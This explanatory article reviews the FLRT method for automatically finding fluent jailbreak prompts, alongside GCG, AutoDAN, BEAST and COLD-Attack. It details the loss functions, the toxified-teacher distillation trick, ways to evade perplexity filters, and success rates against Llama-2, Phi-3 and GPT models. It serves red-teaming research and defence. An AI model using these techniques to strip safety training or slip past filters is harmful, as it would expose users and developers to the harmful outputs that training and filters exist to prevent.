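# Fluent Student-Teacher Redteaming: Thompson and Sklar's method for finding readable adversarial prompts

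## Gibberish attacks and perplexity filters before July 2024

Fluent student-teacher redteaming, or FLRT, is an automatic method for finding readable text that makes a language model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. T. Ben Thompson and Michael Sklar, of the research group Confirm Labs, described it in *FLRT*, which they posted on 24 July 2024 and revised on 1 October. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, ideally before a hostile attacker does. The best-known automatic attack on language models at the time produced gibberish that a simple filter could detect, and the attacks that produced readable text worked poorly against models with thorough safety training. Thompson and Sklar wanted an attack that produced readable text and still worked well against such models.

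A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands, a probability of coming next. Software picks a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Both the attacks and the filters rely on this probability.

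Safety training is further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and an adversarial prompt is input text that defeats it. People wrote the first adversarial prompts by hand, using role-play and similar tricks. Searching for them by gradient requires white-box access, which means access to a model's weights, gradients or internal activations and not only its replies. Anyone has this access to an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama-2. But as Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, someone who has the weights can remove the safety training by fine-tuning and doesn't need an adversarial prompt. White-box attacks still matter because prompts that work on an open model sometimes transfer to a closed one, and because developers can use the attacks to test their own models before release.

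### How GCG searches

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack that set the pattern for later ones. GCG adds a suffix of about twenty tokens to an unchanged harmful request. The suffix can start as a row of exclamation marks, and GCG changes one token at a time to try to lower a loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's reply will begin with a chosen target text.

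With twenty positions and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, there are hundreds of thousands of possible single-token changes, too many to try at every step. GCG narrows them down with a gradient. It represents the token at each position as a vector of zeros with a single 1, and estimates how the loss would change if the 1 moved to a different entry. The estimate is linear, and it is often wrong because a token cannot change by a small amount, so GCG uses it only to make a shortlist. It then draws a random sample of changes from the shortlist, runs the model on each resulting prompt, keeps the prompt with the lowest loss, and repeats. An older method, AutoPrompt, did much the same but chose one position in advance at each step. Zou and colleagues found that searching all positions at once made a surprisingly large difference. Jain and colleagues estimated that the original attack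 used 513,000 model evaluations, five to six orders of magnitude more than attacks on image classifiers.

The target text is always an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. Optimizing a prompt to produce such a target is called token forcing. Zou and colleagues chose not to target a complete harmful answer because many different answers would do, and the model may assign any particular one a low probability. A full answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a universal prompt that works for many. They included the restatement because, if the target is only "Sure", the search can succeed with a suffix that changes the subject, for instance by asking for a joke. The method relies on the assumption that once a reply has opened with agreement, compliance is its most probable continuation.

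This loss does not score the prompt's own wording. Readable strings are a tiny fraction of all possible token strings, so a search that does not account for readability will almost never find one. Editing in place makes readable prompts even harder to find, because a new word early in a sentence can stop the rest from making sense.

### Perplexity as a filter

Gibberish is easy to recognise, and perplexity turns the recognition into a number. A language model computes the probability of each token in a text given the tokens before it. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the token's surprise, in units called nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over all *t* tokens:

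perplexity = exp( −(1/*t*) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

An average surprise of 3.5 nats per token gives a perplexity of about 33, equivalent to choosing among 33 equally likely tokens at each step. An average of 11.5 nats gives about 100,000. A model that assigned equal probability to every token would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size. If the vocabulary has fewer than 100,000 tokens, a perplexity of 100,000 therefore means that the model assigns the text a lower probability than uniform guessing would.

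Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GCG to produce 1,407 adversarial prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small older model. Nearly 90 per cent scored above 1,000. All scored above 200 except those that still contained the initial exclamation marks. Those prompts do not work as attacks, and they scored below 18 because repeated symbols are highly predictable. Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in a standard test set, and on five open models the filter caught virtually every GCG prompt.

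Perplexity filters can flag harmless prompts. When Alon and Kamfonas measured about 175,000 ordinary prompts, some had perplexities ten times higher than the adversarial ones, including short phrases, program code, mathematics, misspelt English and text in other languages. Jain and colleagues' filter flagged roughly one harmless instruction in ten, a rate they called untenable for a filter that simply blocks what it flags. Even a small typo can raise perplexity sharply. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives "This film is good" a GPT-2 perplexity of 137, which rises to 1,045 with an extra "d" at the end. Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false alarms by training a classifier on both perplexity and prompt length, since GCG prompts are long and most high-perplexity harmless prompts are short. The classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks in their test data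 but missed all 23 jailbreaks written by hand, because these read like normal text.

An automatic attack that produced fluent text would therefore pass a perplexity filter. Jain and colleagues tried to build one by adding a perplexity term to GCG's loss. As they gave the term more weight, the success rate soon fell below that of the plain harmful request with no attack. They concluded that the optimiser could not satisfy both terms of the loss, and suggested that filters might be stronger for language than they had been for images, though they left open whether better optimisers would change this.

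*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter, tested on malicious instructions in emails, still worked poorly against an attack that produces readable text, though it worked extremely well against one that produces unreadable text. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) adds that perplexity has become a de facto constraint that attacks must meet, but that its values are not comparable across the models that compute them, which makes attacks harder to compare.

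### The first fluent attacks

*AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) writes the prompt from left to right, as a language model does, instead of editing a fixed string, and so avoids the failure that Jain and colleagues had met. (Liu and colleagues gave the same name to a different attack that year.) Zhu and Zhang's attack picks each new token by adding two scores, one for readability, measured by the token's probability given the text so far, and one for its effect on the forced opening. When many next words would read naturally, the attack goal decides between them, but the readability score dominates when grammar leaves only one sensible continuation, which keeps the text readable.

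Zhu and colleagues reported perplexities for Vicuna, an open chat model, that show how much this changed the attack. The last column converts them to average surprise.

| Text | Perplexity | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN suffixes | 12 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary user prompts (median) | 126 | 4.8 |
| Filter threshold that flags 10% of ordinary prompts | 884 | 6.8 |
| GCG suffixes with a perplexity penalty | 1,143 | 7.0 |
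| GCG suffixes | 287,884 | 12.6 |

AutoDAN's text was more predictable than what people normally type, so no sensible perplexity threshold could block it. For Llama-2, however, Zhu and colleagues reported in an appendix that they had to give the attack goal more weight. This raised the perplexity to about 770, and the attack still succeeded on only about a third of new requests.

BEAST, introduced by Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024), uses no gradients. It draws candidate next tokens from the victim model's own predictions, which keeps the text fairly natural, and at each step it keeps the several partial prompts that make the forced opening most likely. BEAST is very fast, but its success rate on Llama-2 was 12 per cent within two minutes. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledged this as a limitation, though two minutes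 is too short to show much about what a longer search would achieve.

*COLD-Attack* (2024) replaces the discrete tokens with continuous scores, combines GCG's loss and the other constraints into one "energy" function, and lowers that energy by noisy gradient steps. A language model then guides the conversion of the scores back into fluent text. The charge of weakness applies less to this method, which Thompson and Sklar credited with a 67 per cent success rate on Llama-2 and considered the best existing competitor to their own. They criticised earlier token-level searches in general for either lacking fluency or failing to reliably break models like Llama-2 and Microsoft's Phi-3.

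### What Confirm Labs learned in 2023

Thompson and Sklar had formed that view while competing in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, hosted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* lists two tracks. In one, participants had to recover secret triggers that the organisers had planted in a model. In the other, the red-teaming track, they had to get Llama-2, a safety-trained model, to produce specific undesirable behaviours. They needed 50 prompts for each of 50 behaviours, and the computing limit allowed about 69 seconds per prompt for the smaller version of the model. Their team, Confirm Labs, won the trigger track for smaller models and came fourth in the corresponding red-teaming track. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) described the experience that January in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*.

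Thompson and Sklar were most disappointed with token forcing. Llama-2 would often produce the forced "yes" and then refuse anyway. One reply opened with cheerful agreement, an emoji and "Just kidding", then ended as an ordinary refusal. Others began the task and broke off mid-sentence. The write-up gives examples but doesn't show how often this happened. In July, they reported the same behaviour in Phi-3 as well, and found that an attack could fail even when its loss was close to zero. They attributed this partly to the search repeatedly finding a shortcut, a prompt that contains part of the target sentence and so encourages the model to repeat it. Llama-2 was especially likely to return to refusing after such an opening.

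The exact choice of opening also made the search harder. For one harmful request, Thompson and Sklar found that Llama-3-8B gave "Here" a probability of 4 in a million as the first word of its reply, and "Sure" a probability of 8 in a thousand trillion, which is 500 million times smaller. A search that targets "Sure" spends much of its computation on a word the model would almost never start with, whether it complied or refused.

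Replacing the goal was difficult. A classifier needs many tokens to detect a harmful reply, but gradients cannot pass back to the prompt through a reply of more than one generated token. The classifier's output also doesn't show whether a failed prompt was close to working. Straznickas and colleagues instead tried to find prompts that moved the model's internal activations towards the average pattern for harmful answers. The signal was too noisy and took too much computation, but they still thought the approach was promising.

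When they added a perplexity penalty to the search, the resulting prompts read worse than normal text of the same perplexity, and one at about 180 was still largely nonsense. They recognised this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once someone optimises for it. Such a prompt could still pass a filter that measures only perplexity, but a human reader would notice the nonsense. The team guessed that using larger models, or several models at once, would make the measure harder to exploit. They also suggested that different models might score such text differently, which could give defenders another way to detect it.

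Even so, they thought fluent attacks were "probably achievable" with gradient-based methods, given a stronger penalty and enough running time. This forecast went against Jain and colleagues' negative result. They had some reason for optimism because tuning GCG's settings had cut their average time to force a given output from 120 seconds to 17, which suggested that published comparisons had understated GCG's performance.

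### Fluent dreaming

The team next tested part of that forecast on an easier problem. Researchers have long studied image models by "dreaming", which means adjusting an image to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible and then looking at the image to learn what the neuron responds to. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) did the same with text. The method scores a prompt by the activation of a chosen internal feature minus a weight λ times the prompt's average surprise. Nobody knows in advance which λ suits a given feature, so the algorithm keeps a population of prompts, each with its own λ, and mutates them using GCG's gradient shortlist. It produces prompts ranging from fluent ones that activate the feature mildly to garbled ones that activate it strongly. GCG is the special case with one prompt and λ equal to zero.

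The experiments used Pythia-12B, an open model. In one, the team searched for twelve-token prompts that would make the model predict the word "dog" without containing it. They measured the model's raw score for "dog" minus the highest raw score for any other token. This difference was −1.6 at a perplexity of 72, 3.2 at 208, and only 4.6 at 18,840, so most of the effect was achievable without gibberish. A perplexity of 208 is high, but short snippets tend to score high anyway. For ordinary twelve-token text, 121 is only one standard deviation above the average on a log scale. In another experiment, the team searched for prompts that activate a neuron that responds to phrases like "for example". They found the misspelling "exmaple", which they would otherwise have had to scan a large body of text to find.

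This was encouraging for fluent attacks, and Thompson and colleagues suggested using the algorithm for them. But getting a model to predict one word is much easier than overriding a refusal for the length of an answer, and Pythia-12B has no safety training to make the search harder. For the harder task, they still needed a goal that a model could not satisfy with just a polite opening. In July they proposed one that rewards the victim model for imitating a copy of itself that complies.

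## How the 2024 method scores and searches for prompts

Like GCG, FLRT changes a candidate prompt a little at a time and keeps the changes that lower a loss. Most of what is new lies in the loss itself, which in its full form has four terms:

L = L_F + L_D + (1/*m*) · Σⱼ (C_XE · L_XE,ⱼ + C_rep · L_rep,ⱼ)

L_F is the token-forcing loss on the first few tokens of the reply. L_D is the distillation loss on the tokens after those, and it falls as the victim model imitates the toxified model more closely. L_XE penalizes text that isn't fluent, and L_rep penalizes repeated tokens. Both are averaged over *m* language models. The constants C_XE and C_rep set the weight given to readability relative to the strength of the attack. Thompson and Sklar did not use every term in every experiment.

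The toxified model is the victim model lightly fine-tuned on harmful replies. A developer may already have a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse, that can be used instead. Before the search begins, the toxified model receives the plain request and writes the first *K* tokens of a reply, which become the target. To score a candidate prompt, the software gives the victim model the prompt followed by the target reply and records the victim's predictions at each position in the reply. One pass through the model covers all *K* positions, so the victim doesn't have to generate any text.

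On the first *F* tokens of the target, the loss is the average surprise:

L_F = −(1/*F*) · Σ log p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁), for *i* from 1 to *F*

This is GCG's loss, except that the target words come from the toxified model instead of a template such as "Sure, here is". Thompson and Sklar don't explain why they kept any forcing. It probably helps because the first few words largely determine whether a reply is a refusal.

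Taking the target from the toxified model avoids openings that the victim is very unlikely to produce. In the Llama-3-8B example, a search that targets "Sure" instead of "Here" starts with a loss 20 nats higher on the first token alone. The toxified model is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the victim and keeps most of its usual phrasing, so the victim could plausibly produce the same reply. The target also varies between victims. For the same request, the toxified Phi-3 began with "Here is" and the toxified Llama-3 with "Here's". Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) later found in *TROPT* that this change of target helped even without the rest of the method.

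### Imitating the toxified model

Distillation normally means training one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. In FLRT the victim model is the student and the toxified model is the teacher, but the student's weights stay fixed and only the prompt changes. At each position in the target reply, the loss compares the two models' probability distributions over the next token. The teacher is given the plain request, the victim is given the request with the adversarial text around it, and both are given the target reply up to that position. The search therefore looks for text that shifts the victim's predictions in the way that fine-tuning shifted the teacher's.

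The usual measure for such a comparison is cross-entropy. With T for the teacher's probabilities and V for the victim's, it is

XE{T, V} = −Σ T(x) · log V(x)

where the sum runs over every token *x* in the vocabulary. In other words, it is the victim's surprise at each possible token, weighted by how likely the teacher considers that token. Suppose the reply so far is "For breakfast I had" and only three words can follow:

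| Next word | Teacher | Victim | Teacher's probability × victim's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| toast | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 × 2.30 = 1.61 |
| eggs | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.32 |
| soup | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.04 |
| Total | | | 1.97 |

If a better prompt brings the victim's probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the total falls to 0.80, the lowest possible value. This minimum is the teacher's entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in its predictions. The difference between the two totals, 1.17, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Since the teacher does not change, its entropy is constant, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) gives the same derivation for a different use of distillation.

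Thompson and Sklar also chose distillation because it puts less pressure on the exact wording. Token forcing would keep pushing "toast" towards a probability of 1, whereas the target in distillation is 0.7, which leaves some probability for "eggs". They expected this to help a prompt generalise. Scoring positions beyond the opening also lets the loss reflect the reversals that had made token forcing fail. If the victim agrees and then gives "but" a high probability where the teacher gives it a low one, the loss goes up. The loss still doesn't capture a refusal that begins after the last scored token.

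They also expected distillation to need less computation, citing *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015). A student can learn more from a teacher's full set of probabilities, which Hinton and his co-authors called soft targets, than from the correct label alone, because the probabilities also show which wrong answers are closer to right. For example, a picture of a BMW is far more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot. In one of their experiments, a small network for recognising handwritten digits made 146 errors on the test set after ordinary training, and 74 when it was also trained to match a larger network's soft targets.

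The argument applies only partly to prompts. Hinton and his co-authors were adjusting a network's weights over a whole training set, while FLRT adjusts a single prompt. They also pointed out that a very confident teacher's soft targets add little to the loss, so they flattened the probabilities. FLRT's formula doesn't do this, so when the toxified model is nearly certain of the next token, distillation has much the same effect as forcing that token.

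### The order of the two models

The distillation loss printed in the paper swaps the victim and teacher in the formula worked through above. It is −Σ V(x) · log T(x), which weights the teacher's negative log probabilities by the victim's probabilities. In the breakfast example this loss also starts at 1.97, but only because the two sets of probabilities happen to mirror each other. A victim that matches the teacher scores 0.80, while one that puts all its probability on "toast" scores 0.36, so the printed loss favours a victim that is more certain than its teacher.

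A loss can put the student first and still reward matching the teacher. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the student-first KL divergence as the de facto standard when a student learns from text that it generated itself. Zucchet and Linderman's *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) writes the full divergence as the student-first cross-entropy minus the student's own entropy. Subtracting the entropy makes a match the best outcome again. The victim that is certain of "toast" still scores 0.36, while the one that agrees with its teacher scores 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. FLRT's printed loss omits the entropy term, which can't be treated as a constant because the victim's entropy changes with every candidate prompt.

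Thompson and Sklar write that their cross-entropy is equivalent to KL divergence "up to an additive offset". This is true only if the teacher comes first in the formula. The printed version puts the victim first, most likely because they swapped the two models when they typed it. If they did run the printed version, it would undercut their argument about exact wording. They generated the target reply greedily, always taking the teacher's most probable token, so the printed loss would push the victim towards those same tokens, much as token forcing does.

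### Matching activations

The alternative form of the distillation term compares what happens inside the two models. As a transformer, the usual kind of language model, processes a token, it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. FLRT takes this list from both models at one chosen layer and computes the squared distance between them, averaged over the tokens of the reply:

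L_D = (1/*K*) · Σ ‖X_victim − X_toxic‖²

For this version Thompson and Sklar fine-tuned only the first few layers of the teacher and compared the two models at a much later layer. They don't say why, but one advantage is that the layers that weren't fine-tuned are identical in both models. If the patterns of numbers match at the chosen layer, the layers above should turn them into nearly the same predictions. The predictions can still differ somewhat because those layers also use the tokens of the prompt, and the two models have different prompts.

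The team's unsuccessful 2023 attempt to match activations used an average pattern for harmful answers as its target, whereas the new target is specific to the request and to each token of the reply. The new loss is a squared distance and isn't measured in nats, so it balances differently against the readability penalties, and Thompson and Sklar gave those penalties a larger weight in the experiments that matched activations. They did not compare the two forms of distillation under equal conditions.

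### Clamping

Some tokens of the target are much easier to obtain than others, and a search can waste effort on perfecting the easy ones. FLRT guards against this by putting a floor under each token's loss:

Clamp(x) = max(x, −ln 0.6)

The floor is 0.51 nats, the loss on a token with a probability of 0.6. Suppose one forced token has a probability of 0.6 and another has 0.01. Without the floor, raising the easy token to 0.99 would lower the loss as much as raising the hard one to about 0.0165. With the floor, only raising the hard token's probability lowers the loss. The floor does little harm, because greedy generation always picks a token whose probability exceeds one half.

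In the distillation term, the clamp puts a floor under the cross-entropy at each position. The cross-entropy in the breakfast example never falls below 0.80, so the clamp would have no effect there. It matters where the teacher is fairly sure of the next word, and it then works much as it does for a forced token. The clamp also breaks the exact equivalence with KL divergence, as Thompson and Sklar acknowledge.

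The paper's printed formula for this step contains another error. It clamps the log-probability without the minus sign that turns it into a surprise. Since a log-probability is never above zero, the clamp would always return 0.51, and the forcing term would be the same for every prompt. The fluency term also lacks its minus sign, so minimising it as printed would favour the least readable text. The formulas given here restore both signs. The experiments probably used the correct signs, since a search that rewarded unreadable text could hardly have produced prompts with low perplexity.

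### Penalties for fluency and repetition

The fluency penalty is the average surprise of the user's message, in other words the logarithm of its perplexity:

L_XE = −(1/*M*) · Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

Here *M* is the number of tokens in the message, which includes the harmful request and the text around it. The adversarial text therefore has to both read well on its own and fit the request.

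Without further safeguards, this penalty produced prompts with low perplexity that no person would call fluent. Thompson and Sklar show a nonsensical one with a perplexity of 17.6 under Llama-2-7B, lower than that of most ordinary prompts. The search lowered perplexity in two ways. One was to repeat a token, or a short run of tokens, dozens of times. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) shows why this works with an example in which the probability of a repeated word rises almost every time the word recurs. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) argues that models learn this tendency from repetitive passages in their training data. After enough copies, each new one is so predictable that it lowers the prompt's average surprise per token, and therefore its perplexity.

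The other way was to find strange text to which the victim model assigns a high probability. FLRT counters this by averaging the penalty over several models, as the team had suggested after the 2023 competition. For some attacks on Llama-2, the additional models were Phi-3 and a small version of Pythia. Averaging surprise gives the geometric mean of the perplexities, so text with a perplexity of 20 on one model and 2,000 on another counts as 200. According to Thompson and Sklar, the search is much less likely to find nonsense to which two or three models all assign a high probability.

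Averaging does little against repetition, since language models in general share that weakness. The repetition penalty therefore counts tokens directly. If *n* is the number of times a token appears in the message, then

L_rep = (1/*M*) · Σ (*n* − 1)^1.5

where the sum runs over the different tokens in the message. A token that appears once costs nothing. One that appears four times costs 3 to the power 1.5, or about 5.2, before weighting. The exponent makes concentrated repetition more expensive than scattered repetition: ten tokens used twice each cost 10 in total, while a single token used eleven times costs 31.6.

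To set the weight of this penalty, Thompson and Sklar considered a single swap that replaces a surprising token with a copy of one already in the prompt. The swap lowers the total surprise by some amount Δ and adds one repetition. It stops being worthwhile if

C_rep ≥ C_XE · Δ

so they chose a value for Δ and set C_rep accordingly. This calculation prices the first repeat of a token. Because of the exponent, the second repeat costs about 1.8 times as much and the third about 2.4 times. A swap that saves more surprise than the repeat costs still pays, so the penalty discourages repetition without ruling it out.

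The repetition penalty ignores how often a word normally occurs. Ten uses of "the" incur a penalty of 27, although a long English paragraph may well contain that many. Thompson and Sklar admit that the term overpenalises such words, and suggest correcting for each token's usual frequency. The perplexity and repetition penalties may not help in other versions of the method. In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) switched both off in their adaptation after finding that the perplexity term rewarded repetition and the repetition penalty gave no benefit.

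Another weakness of perplexity is that it mostly reflects how well each token fits its neighbours. When Thompson and Sklar started a long prompt from random tokens, patches of English, French and Japanese formed in different places and grew, each fairly fluent on its own. They compared this to crystallisation. They avoided the problem by starting from an empty prompt or from text that already made sense.

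### The search

Each round of the search takes the best prompt so far and makes a batch of altered copies, each with a token inserted, deleted or swapped at a random position, or added at the end. FLRT, as the paper describes it, follows BEAST in drawing a shortlist of new tokens from a language model's predictions, so most proposals already fit the words before them. GCG uses gradients to choose replacement tokens instead. FLRT then picks from the shortlist at random and scores every altered copy with the full loss. The prompt can change length within set limits, and in Thompson and Sklar's tests longer prompts reached a lower loss. FLRT stores the best candidates it has seen in a buffer, so it can return to an earlier one when the latest changes don't lower the loss. GCG keeps only one prompt, and a round of poor proposals can leave it with a worse one. FLRT stores its candidates as ordinary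 text, partly because different models divide text into tokens differently, and partly because some token sequences turn into other tokens when someone types the same text into a chat window. The search usually finds a working attack long before it stops, and the prompt keeps getting more fluent for many rounds after that.

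## What the paper measured, and how it compares with GCG

Thompson and Sklar tested FLRT on AdvBench, a set of 520 short harmful requests from the benchmark that Zou and colleagues designed for GCG. They attacked four small open chat models: Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. In the main experiment, each search produced a prompt for one request and one model. The model then wrote one reply, choosing the most probable token at each step. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the reply from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.8 counted as a success. The grading instructions covered whether the reply was harmful and an example of the requested task, but not whether its content was accurate or useful.

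| Victim model | Success rate | Failures out of 520 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99.4% | 3 | 13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 96.0% | 21 | 33 |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.5% | 34 | 33 |
| Phi-3-mini | 95.4% | 24 | 287 |

Vicuna is a weak test of an attack. In *COLD-Attack*'s experiments, it complied with 30 per cent of requests without any attack, compared with 4 per cent for Llama-2, and GCG had already broken Vicuna on 99 requests out of 100. Thompson and Sklar recommend Llama-2 for comparing methods, because its weights are public, its developers trained it strongly to refuse, and many papers report results on it.

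Attacks on Phi-3 succeeded about as often as attacks on the Llama models, but the prompts that worked on Phi-3 were much stranger. A perplexity of 287 means about 2.2 nats more surprise per token than a perplexity of 33. Some of the difference may come from how perplexity was measured, since each target model scored its own prompts.

### The comparison on Llama-2

Thompson and Sklar compare their Llama-2 result with published figures for six other attacks, including two not yet described here. *AdvPrompter* (2024) trains a language model to write adversarial suffixes, so each new suffix takes very little computation. *ASETF* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) optimises a suffix as a series of continuous vectors, which avoids searching over separate tokens, and then uses a second model to translate the vectors into readable text.

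| Attack | Success on Llama-2 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 56% | over 100,000 |
| AutoDAN | 31% | 769 |
| BEAST | 12% | "low" |
| AdvPrompter | 23.4% | 87 |
| ASETF | 37% | 33 |
| COLD-Attack | 67.1% | 26.5 |
| FLRT | 96.0% | 33 |

This ranking is only rough, because the rivals' figures come from earlier papers that used different requests, graders and time limits. GCG's 56 per cent and BEAST's 12 per cent both cover the first 100 requests of AdvBench. Sadasivan and colleagues counted a success if any one of five replies lacked a standard refusal phrase.

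The AdvPrompter row combines results from two versions of the attack. The basic version had a perplexity of 87 and succeeded on 8 per cent of requests. The 23.4 per cent comes from a version that started from suffixes found against another model and had a perplexity of 159. Both success rates are for requests used in training, and on new requests they fell to 1 and 12.5 per cent. ASETF's 37 per cent is also doubtful, because Wang and colleagues report 59 per cent with GPT-3.5 as the grader. Thompson and Sklar cite Wang and colleagues' paper under a different title, so they may have used another version.

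GCG itself shows how much the conditions matter. Several of these papers ran it on Llama-2 as a baseline, with one suffix per request:

| Source | Success by refusal phrases | Success by AI grader | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 56% | – | – |
| *AdvPrompter* | 24% | – | 97,381 |
| *COLD-Attack* | 90% | 68% | 5,740 |
| Wang and colleagues | 90% | 61% | 1,513 |

The perplexities differ partly because the papers scored different text. *AdvPrompter* measures the suffix alone, while Thompson and Sklar measure the whole user message, including the request. For example, a readable 15-token request might average 4 nats per token, and a 20-token gibberish suffix 11.5. The suffix alone would then have a perplexity of about 99,000, while the whole message, which averages 8.3 nats per token, would have a perplexity of about 4,000. The difference is much smaller for a fluent attack,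 where the request and suffix have similar averages.

The 56 per cent isn't GCG's best published result on Llama-2 either. Zou and colleagues also optimised one universal suffix on 25 requests at once, and it succeeded on 84 of 100 new requests, as judged by string matching. Surprisingly, this universal suffix did better than suffixes made for each request, possibly because it can't use the shortcut of quoting part of one particular target sentence. The result has been hard to reproduce. The universal GCG suffixes in *AdvPrompter* succeeded on 1 per cent of new requests.

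### How the grader changes the result

String matching counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. It can miss real successes and count false ones. *AdvPrompter* describes a reply that opened with "I'm sorry" and then supplied the harmful material, which the check counted as a failure. In another case, the suffix had changed the meaning of the request, and the check counted harmless advice on preventing cyberbullying as a success.

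On balance, grading by refusal phrases overstates the attacker's success. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on newer models and graded the replies both by refusal phrases and with GPT-4o. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the success rate was 93 per cent by refusal phrases and 63 per cent by GPT-4o. On Llama-3.2-1B it was 69 per cent and 40 per cent. If GCG's 56 per cent on Llama-2 shrank in the same proportion, it would fall to between 32 and 38 per cent. FLRT's figure already comes from the stricter kind of grading, so the comparison is probably unfair to FLRT on this point.

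On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, GCG succeeded only 4 per cent of the time by GPT-4o's judgement, though requests for harmful program code did better, at 12 per cent. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, and suggest that the search has more trouble finding good solutions in them. Their evidence is thin, because the three models come from three developers and differ in much more than size, and the searches tried only about a thirteenth as many candidate prompts as the original GCG experiments. The result does show that a GCG search this small achieves little against a model of this kind.

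COLD-Attack is the fairest comparison in the Llama-2 table. Its 67.1 per cent success rate covers all 520 requests, with GPT-4 as the grader. Its test left out Llama-2's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's message, as do the Llama-2 templates that Thompson and Sklar print. On a subset of 50 requests, restoring the system prompt cut COLD-Attack's success rate from 66 to 38 per cent. The two papers measured perplexity with different models, so the figures of 26.5 and 33 are not strictly comparable. Grading differences alone are unlikely to explain the 29-point gap in success rate, and FLRT was very likely the stronger attack under these conditions.

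The comparison can't show which part of FLRT caused the difference in results, because the method changed the loss, the choice of new tokens and the prompt length all at once, and the paper includes no run without the distillation term. The first controlled comparisons appeared in 2026.

### Cost

Each search took about 15 minutes on an H100, a data-centre GPU, for the 7B and 8B models, and 10 minutes for Phi-3. At 15 minutes each, the 520 requests take 130 GPU-hours per model. Thompson and Sklar put the cost below one dollar per prompt and describe their method as slower than existing automated tools. GCG took much longer in the tests reported in *COLD-Attack*, at nearly four hours per request on Llama-2, although on an older GPU. COLD-Attack itself took 15 minutes on that GPU. AdvPrompter needs about 16 hours of training on two GPUs for each 7B target model, but almost no time per prompt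 afterwards.

### Whether the prompts were fluent

The experiment behind the 96 per cent figure doesn't support the 2024 paper's description, in its abstract, of prompts that "appear similar to human-written prompts". For that experiment, Thompson and Sklar left out the repetition penalty and measured fluency with the victim model alone, and they say that the resulting prompts often repeat tokens. Those two omitted safeguards were meant to prevent scores like the perplexity of 33.

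Such prompts could still pass a perplexity filter. Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, which is above 100 according to *COLD-Attack*. The prompts for Vicuna and the two Llama models would probably pass, but many of those for Phi-3 might not. A second filter that counted repeated tokens might catch some of the prompts that passed the first.

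The paper gives examples of prompts for single requests with the extra penalties switched on, but no success rate for them across AdvBench. One prompt for Llama-2, with a perplexity of 86, strings together plausible but mostly unrelated phrases, some of them about printing T-shirts. Another search started from a well-known handwritten jailbreak in which the model plays an evil chatbot, and ended with a muddled but mostly English story about charts. Thompson and Sklar report no ratings by human readers. They call human-like fluency a challenging objective and see substantial room for better ways to measure it.

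Some of the readable text is informative, though. A five-minute search against Llama-3-8B on three requests produced a prompt with a remark that the information was already public and a call for a creative answer. People use both tricks when they write jailbreaks by hand, and the search found them without any examples. Thompson and Sklar say the prompt also worked on new requests, but don't say how often.

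### The universal prompt

Thompson and Sklar report only one result across AdvBench with every penalty switched on, and it is for a universal prompt. They optimised the prompt on ten requests and three models together (Llama-2, Phi-3 and Vicuna). All three models also contributed to the fluency and repetition penalties. The search ran for 15 hours on one H100, although the loss had mostly stopped falling after three hours.

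| Model | Perplexity | New requests | Ten training requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 106 | 90% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 124 | 90% | 90% |
| Phi-3-mini | 123 | 88% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | – | 69% | – |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | – | 15% | – |
| GPT-4-turbo | – | 14% | – |
| GPT-4o | – | 12% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 242 | 3% | – |

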